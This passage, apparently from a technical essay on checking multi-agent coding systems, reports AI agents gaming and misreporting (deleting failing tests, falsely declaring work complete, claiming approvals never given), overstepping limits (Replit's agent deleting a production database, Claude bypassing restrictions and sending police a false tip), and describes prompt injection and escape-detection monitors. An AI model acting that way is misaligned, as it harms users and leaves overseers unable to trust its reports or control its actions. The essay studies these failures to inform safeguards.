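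*When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) tries to compare self-review with review by a different model, using 30 pieces of code written by Claude Opus 4.6. Opus reviewed the code in some conditions, and a model from another developer, such as GPT-5.4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, reviewed it in others. The design can't separate the effect of a reviewer's independence from that of its ability, because the models differ in both. The records of the self-reviews are also doubtful. In one run, 92% of the reported findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files, so they may not be genuine model output. Without a reliable self-review baseline, the study can't establish how much a different model adds.

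False alarms are better documented. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that models systematically criticise correct code for failing its requirements, and that more elaborate prompts can make this worse. Telling a reviewer to look harder for missed bugs may therefore raise *f* as well as *c*.

The number of bugs a reviewer finds is therefore limited evidence of how well it works. Cognition's figure for its own reviewer, for example, leaves out the bugs it misses and the correct code that gets changed because of its reviews. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), a study of Claude and Codex as each other's reviewers, uses a stricter standard. It measures whether the final program is more correct than the draft, and counts the programs that review fixed separately from those it broke.

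It should help to give the reviewer something to check against that came from neither the reviewer nor the model that wrote the code. *The Specification as Quality Gate* describes a review system in industrial use that compared patches with specifications written by people, and reports that developers' adoption of its suggestions was 90.9% higher than with an ordinary model reviewer. Adoption doesn't prove that a suggestion is correct, but developers have some reason to reject suggestions that waste their time.

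### False reports of success

None of these checks catch errors if nobody runs them and the agent reports that they passed. The risk is greater in a team, because a lead agent often sees only a subagent's final message.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) looked for such reports in 8,600 real coding sessions. About half came from SWE-chat, a public collection, and the rest from Transluce, the research organisation that ran the study. A language model scored each session against a written rubric. In SWE-chat, 1.8% of sessions contained severe overselling, such as declaring unfinished work complete, and 1.9% contained severe cases of an agent weakening review without permission. In Transluce's own sessions, the rates were 0.1% and 0.0%. The gap has no clear explanation because the two sets may differ in models, users and tasks.

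In one session, an agent converting a set of integration tests removed a test it could not get to work, noted this in its reasoning, and then told the user that the tests were converted. The code compiled and passed the linter. In other sessions, agents claimed approval that review agents had not given.

If the 1.8% rate of severe false reports also applied to subagents, and the errors were independent, a lead agent that received 20 reports would have about a 30% chance of getting at least one severe false report. No one has measured the rate for subagents, but the calculation is a reason to have the harness run the tests itself and pass on the actual output.

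### Gaming the tests

An agent can also satisfy a task's checks while violating its intent, which *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines as reward hacking. The agent might delete a failing test, write code that recognises a test's inputs and returns the expected answers, or look up a published solution. NIST, the US standards agency, calls looking up a published solution "solution contamination" and reports a case from SWE-bench Verified.

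The formula doesn't hold here because it treats *c* as a property of the check alone, but an agent that works to pass a visible test tends to produce the errors that the test can't detect.

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Each rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%. Google's models varied widely, with 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon, 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, the highest of the 20.

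Gray Swan counted an agent as cheating if it tampered with the scorer, reached a goal in a way that defeated the goal's purpose, or crossed a boundary it should have respected. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to free up space in a build cache, a store of compiled files that several teams shared. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using and finished without reporting it. Gemini 3.8 Flash's score of 62.8% counts all three kinds of cheating, so the share of runs in which it gamed the tests may be lower. The results come from 25 chosen scenarios and do not give the rate of cheating in everyday programming, but they do show that the choice of model can matter more than any refinement of the checks.

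Telling models not to cheat reduces cheating, but not enough to rely on. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking challenges. With no warning against cheating, the models passed 41.5% of attempts on average but solved only 26.1% honestly. A strict prompt that listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure cut cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Some of the remaining cheating shifted from web searches to probing the test infrastructure, and four models cheated more with a warning than without one. Hacking challenges reward the search for loopholes, so models may cheat less on ordinary coding tasks.

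Asking an agent afterwards whether it cheated is also unreliable. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five models on security tasks and used another model to look for forbidden actions in their reasoning and behaviour. All five cheated, and AISI treats its counts as lower bounds because the monitor can miss cases. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, the models described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time.

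A harness can prevent the crudest forms of cheating, such as changing the tests, by running them from a copy that the agent can't edit. Hidden tests also keep the agent from writing code to fit them. Neither measure helps if the agent can find the right answer on the internet.

### Finding the agent and step at fault

When a team of agents fails despite its checks, someone has to find out which agent caused the failure and at which step. Researchers call this fault or failure attribution. Kim and colleagues' error amplification measure compares the failure rates of whole systems, so it can't locate a mistake within a run.

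Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, gave the problem a precise form. Let Z(τ) be 1 if the run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τ[i, t] be the same run with agent *i*'s action at step *t* corrected. The action is a decisive error if

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ[i, t]) = 0

and the earliest decisive error gets the blame. The researchers collected 184 failures from 127 systems in a dataset called Who&When and had people label the agent and step responsible. Labelling took many hours, and the annotators were often unsure. The best automatic results were 53.5% for naming the agent and only 14.2% for naming the step.

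The definition of blame is open to dispute. Suppose an architect agent forgets to specify how the weekday program should report 30 February, the engineer guesses wrongly, and a tester that is supposed to test impossible dates approves the program without trying one. Under Who&When's rule the architect is at fault, because correcting the design would have saved the run. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, would blame the tester, because the run could still have been saved until the tester failed to do its job. Which agent's mistake is the better target depends on whether someone wants to improve the design template or the checks.

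Chen and colleagues also found that attribution needs the text each agent received as well as what it wrote. Their benchmark has 220 failures, 44 of them from SWE-agent on real repositories. With full records, an attributing agent named the responsible component in 65.9% of cases and the step in 30.3%. Without the inputs and the description of the system, these rates fell to about 54% and 17%. Rerunning the system from suspected steps raised step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%. These figures all come from tests in which the attributing agent knew the correct answer to the original task, which a programmer debugging a failed run usually doesn't. Without that answer, step accuracy fell from 30.3% to 26.1%.

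Newer models do much better on Who&When. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested them on short traces, averaging 9 steps, and long ones, averaging 29. The best step accuracy was 52.4% on the short traces, with GPT-5.6 Terra, and 39.3% on the long ones, with Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Opus 5 named the right agent in 82.1% of the long traces but the right step in only 35.7%. The percentages fit 28 long traces, so the two Claude models differ in step accuracy by a single trace.

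The same researchers found signs of the correct answer inside small models that failed to give it. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to pick out the faulty step. On the short traces, Qwen 7B scored 14.3% with the best prompt, while a probe on its activations scored 47.6%. The researchers conclude that the model encodes the information without expressing it. But unlike the prompted model, the probe was trained on labelled traces, so some of the gain may come from regularities in the benchmark.

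Trace length remains the main obstacle to finding the step that caused a failure. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *DCFA* that earlier methods' step accuracy on Who&When was around 15% for traces of 10 steps and close to zero for traces approaching 100. Their method, which maps how each step depends on earlier ones before looking for the cause, improves step accuracy by up to 8.27%. Coding agents routinely run for more than 100 steps. Programmers can narrow the search more reliably with a harness that tests the code after each merge and saves every version, because the fault must lie between the last version that passed and the first that failed. This works only for faults that a test can detect.

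## Permissions, review and human oversight

Wrong code does no damage until someone merges and runs it, so tests and reviewers have time to find the fault, but an unwanted action takes effect as soon as the harness runs the tool call. An agent that deletes customer records, sends a password to an outsider or submits a form on another organisation's website does the harm before anyone sees a patch. This can happen even when the patch is correct. For example, an agent could fix a date library correctly but wipe a database while testing the fix.

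### The Replit deletion and Claude's actions on real websites

In July 2025, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin spent 12 days trying out the coding agent of Replit, a platform for building and hosting applications. The agent deleted his production database during a code freeze meant to prevent any changes. It later said that it had "violated explicit instructions", according to Tom's Hardware. It also told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered it manually. In posts reproduced by LatestLY, Lemkin says that the rollback function worked after all.

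The agent's explanation, that it had "panicked instead of thinking", is weak evidence of the cause, because a model can produce a plausible story about any event in its history. A simpler explanation for the damage is that the freeze was only an instruction, and the agent still had access to the live database.

Replit responded mostly by limiting what the agent could access. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback and a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. NDTV reports that he also promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation.

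Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, reports that Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee, and used URL shorteners to get past limits in its own web-fetching tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. In one case, Claude sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) quotes the form: "I may have information regarding this case".

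Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal. It notified the agencies, briefed the White House and switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could check its security and monitoring. According to PyTorchKR's Korean summary of the report, the cases it describes in detail arose in ordinary tasks such as web searches, data collection and filling in forms. In most of them, Claude couldn't finish the task as given and worked around the obstacle instead of stopping, which Anthropic calls persistence. Anthropic thinks clearer statements of what each task allowed might have prevented some cases, but it also expects users to give agents ambiguous tasks every day.

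Persistence is hard to remove because it also makes an agent useful. In the weekday example, a test failed after the agent's first edit, and the agent looked for another way to complete the task. But a login page can look like just another obstacle, similar to a missing package, even though it is there to keep the agent out.

### Prompt injection

Replit's agent and Claude both went wrong without an attacker. Text written by an outsider can also steer an agent into acting against its user, which security researchers call prompt injection.

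The weakness arises because the agent loop puts the user's request, a source file and a stranger's comment on a bug report into a single sequence of tokens. Markers show where each piece came from, and developers train models to give tool output less authority than the user's words, but the model can still get this ranking wrong. A database can receive a command and its data through separate inputs so that it never runs the data as a command, but language models have no equivalent separation. An agent also cannot ignore all advice in tool output, because an error message that recommends installing a missing package is often right.

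Prompt injection is most dangerous when an agent has access to private data, reads untrusted text and can communicate externally. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". The untrusted text can lead the agent to collect the private data and send it out. Removing any one of the three prevents this theft but not other harm. For example, an agent that can't communicate externally can still delete files.

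Dividing the abilities to read outside content, access secrets and send messages among several agents doesn't necessarily make a system safer. Suppose one subagent reads outside web pages, and the lead agent holds the passwords and can send messages. If the subagent copies a hidden instruction into its report, the lead agent receives that instruction as the result of its own tool call. The programmer therefore has to consider what the agents can do together. Restricting the report to a fixed format, such as a list of version numbers, leaves less room for instructions than free text does.

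### Controls from setup to recovery

The earliest control is *least privilege*, which means giving an agent only the access its task requires. If Replit's agent had had only the password for the development database, it could not have deleted the production data. Least privilege doesn't prevent an agent from misusing access it needs, so an agent that has to fill in forms can still enter false information.

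A *sandbox* can stop a mistaken delete command from touching files outside the project folder, but it can't protect against a gap in its own configuration. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. The instructions made matters worse because they presented real systems as part of an exercise.

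During the run, the harness can require a person's *approval* for individual actions. AutoGen's `ALWAYS` mode is an early example. A user can refuse a request to drop a database table, but may approve a request to run the project's test script without knowing that the script empties a folder first.

*Automatic screening* replaces or supplements the person with a program, often another model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier for the company's test environments, meant to detect unexpected internet access and attempts to probe or escape the environment. When it detects one of these, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Such a classifier would probably miss a false statement made through a permitted action, because the action would not look like an escape attempt.

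*Tests before merging* apply only to code. They would catch the broken `from_day_of_year` in the date library, but not a fix that copies 50 lines from another file instead of calling the existing function. *Code review* can catch the copied lines, but it happens too late to prevent anything the agent did outside the repository while writing them.

*Logs and rollback* help after the other safeguards have failed. Rollback restored Lemkin's data even though the agent had said it wouldn't work, which is a good reason to test recovery separately rather than ask the agent. But rollback can't make a leaked password secret again or undo a message that the police have read.

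Logs also have to be complete and searchable. Anthropic's first search for its security incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a case from January 2026, which the company found in August. It then scanned 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that an initial filter had flagged. This search found no other cases as severe. People could not read that many transcripts, so reviewing agents' logs at this scale now depends on a model.

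### Approving each step or limiting the damage

A rough formula helps in comparing these controls. If agents take N actions, a share *h* of them would be harmful, the controls miss a share *m* of the harmful ones, and each miss costs D on average, then

expected loss = N × h × m × D

Approval and screening lower *m*. Least privilege and sandboxes lower *h* by making some harmful actions impossible, and lower *D* by limiting the damage from others. Backups also lower *D*.

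Suppose agents take 10,000 actions, one in 1,000 is harmful, and a user who reads every request catches 80% of the harmful ones. At five seconds per request, the user spends almost 14 hours to stop eight harmful actions and misses two. The company may lose its records if those two reach a live database, but it loses only a few minutes if they reach a disposable copy.

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code's users accepted 93% of its permission requests. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer in the example above would accept 99.9%. But a careful user and one who approves requests without reading them produce almost the same record, and a long run of harmless requests gives the careful user little reason to stay careful.

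In usage data that Anthropic published in February 2026, new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They seem to have moved from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when it goes wrong, though they may also have had different tasks. Interrupting works well for edits on a branch, which are easy to correct later, but a deletion that takes half a second is over before the user can stop it.

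For most coding work, running the agent in a sandbox and reviewing the result is therefore a better default than frequent approval requests. Approval is still worth the interruption for the few actions that reach outside the sandbox and can't be undone, such as releasing software to customers or sending a message in the user's name. Users are also more likely to read the requests when there are few of them. However, this arrangement moves most of the human work to the final review, and reviewers have limited time.

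### How much review people can do

The best evidence on that limit comes from a software company whose chief technology officer told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

| | Before | By April 2026 |
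|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The company met its target, but AI adoption explains only part of the increase. The researchers' main estimate is that adoption multiplied a developer's output by 1.46. Total pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of 1.5, so the average load per reviewer roughly doubled. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month and approved twice as many others without comment.

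The falling percentages understate the change. For every 100 pull requests the company had in the earlier period, it now has 310. The number without human review rose from 11 to 99, about ninefold, and the amount of unreviewed code grew even more when measured in lines.

The share of pull requests that developers reverted, or undid after merging, did not rise. He and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but developers revert a change only if they notice a fault soon enough and decide to remove the whole change. They may never revert code that leaks data slowly or makes the next feature harder to write. With fewer people reading the code, faults that cause no visible failure are also more likely to go unnoticed.

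Developers can also repair a bad change with another change instead of reverting it. At the level of AI use in April 2026, bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. The researchers could not tell whether the extra fixes dealt with old faults or new ones. In the two weeks after developers merged AI-written code, they were no more likely to open bug fixes than new features. This makes a wave of quick repairs less likely, but it does not rule out faults that take months to appear.

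This company also had favourable conditions, including unlimited spending on AI tools, so the gain in output may be smaller elsewhere. Review has also declined beyond this company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the repositories of 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. By June 2026, human reviewers' comments per line of code had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level on pull requests with traceable AI use, and to 46% on the rest. The second group includes AI-written code that left no trace, so the comparison doesn't measure how much review of human-written code declined.

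Open-source projects rely heavily on volunteers to review code. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% of 239 survey respondents reported having more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by a person with AI were closed without explicit review. Those from contributors with little ownership of the code went through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members, the reverse of the pattern for code written by people alone.

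### Would a maintainer merge it?

Less review matters because agents' patches are often not ready to merge. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, had maintainers judge agents' patches that passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human contributors, could not revise their patches after feedback.

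In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) present a Cognition benchmark built around the same question, whether a project's maintainer would merge the change. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) has larger tasks and stricter criteria. More than 20 open-source developers each spent over 40 hours per task on problems from projects they maintain. The prompts leave some requirements unstated, as real requests do. One criterion is whether an agent given a report of a bug in one place also fixes the same bug in a related place, which is what the date library required.

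A solution's score is the weighted total of the criteria it meets, or zero if it fails any criterion the maintainers consider essential. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 45.5% at the launch in October. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% in November, the best result in the comparison published in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

That doesn't mean maintainers would merge 49.1% of its patches, because a partly satisfactory solution earns partial credit. The standard is also stricter than everyday practice. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, often because Cognition's checks found cases the original had missed. Some code that people wrote and accepted would presumably lose points too. Even so, reviewers would still have a lot to find, especially with cheaper models. Kimi K3 fell from 44.2% on the previous version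 to 17.7% on this one, while Opus 5.5 fell from 54.6% to 45.5%.

Decrypt reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but that a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The lab's agents therefore completed only about one change in eight without human help. The figure doesn't measure how much labour remains, because steering could mean one short correction or an afternoon of them.

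### Who answers for a change

Suppose a lead agent fails to pass on the user's rule against renaming public functions, and its subagent renames `from_day_of_year`. A reviewer agent approves the patch, a developer merges it without comment, and a customer's payroll program stops working.

An agent can't compensate the customer or lose its job, so people and companies have to be responsible for what it does. The developer who merged the patch is responsible for accepting it, and the person who started the run is responsible for the access and instructions they gave the agent. The company is responsible for the process, including whether the developer had time to read the patch. If reviewers have to approve twice as many changes as before, blaming the last person who approved the patch would miss the main cause. Contracts and the law may divide the costs differently, but applying them also requires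 knowing what happened.

The record has to let someone trace the rename back to the missing rule.

| Question | Record that answers it |
|---|---|
| Who wanted the change, and on what terms? | The user's original request, with a name |
| What did each agent know? | The full text it received, including messages from other agents |
| What could it do? | Its model, tools and permissions at the time |
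| Which edits did it make? | A separate commit for each agent, with the commit it started from |
| What did anyone check? | Test output on the merged code, saved by the harness |
| Who accepted the result? | The person who approved the merge, and the version they saw |

The agents' inputs matter most in this example. A reviewer who saw only the outputs would see the subagent make the rename and might conclude that it had disobeyed the user, when it had never received the rule. The harness should write the log, not the agents, because agents have claimed approvals that no reviewer gave. The log should also be protected as strongly as the code, because it may contain passwords and customer data that an agent read.

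Existing records are often incomplete. The company that He and colleagues studied labelled pull requests as AI-written, but its usage data didn't show which model a developer had used. A merge record can show that a developer approved a change, but not that they read it, and about half of the company's pull requests received only an approval without comments.
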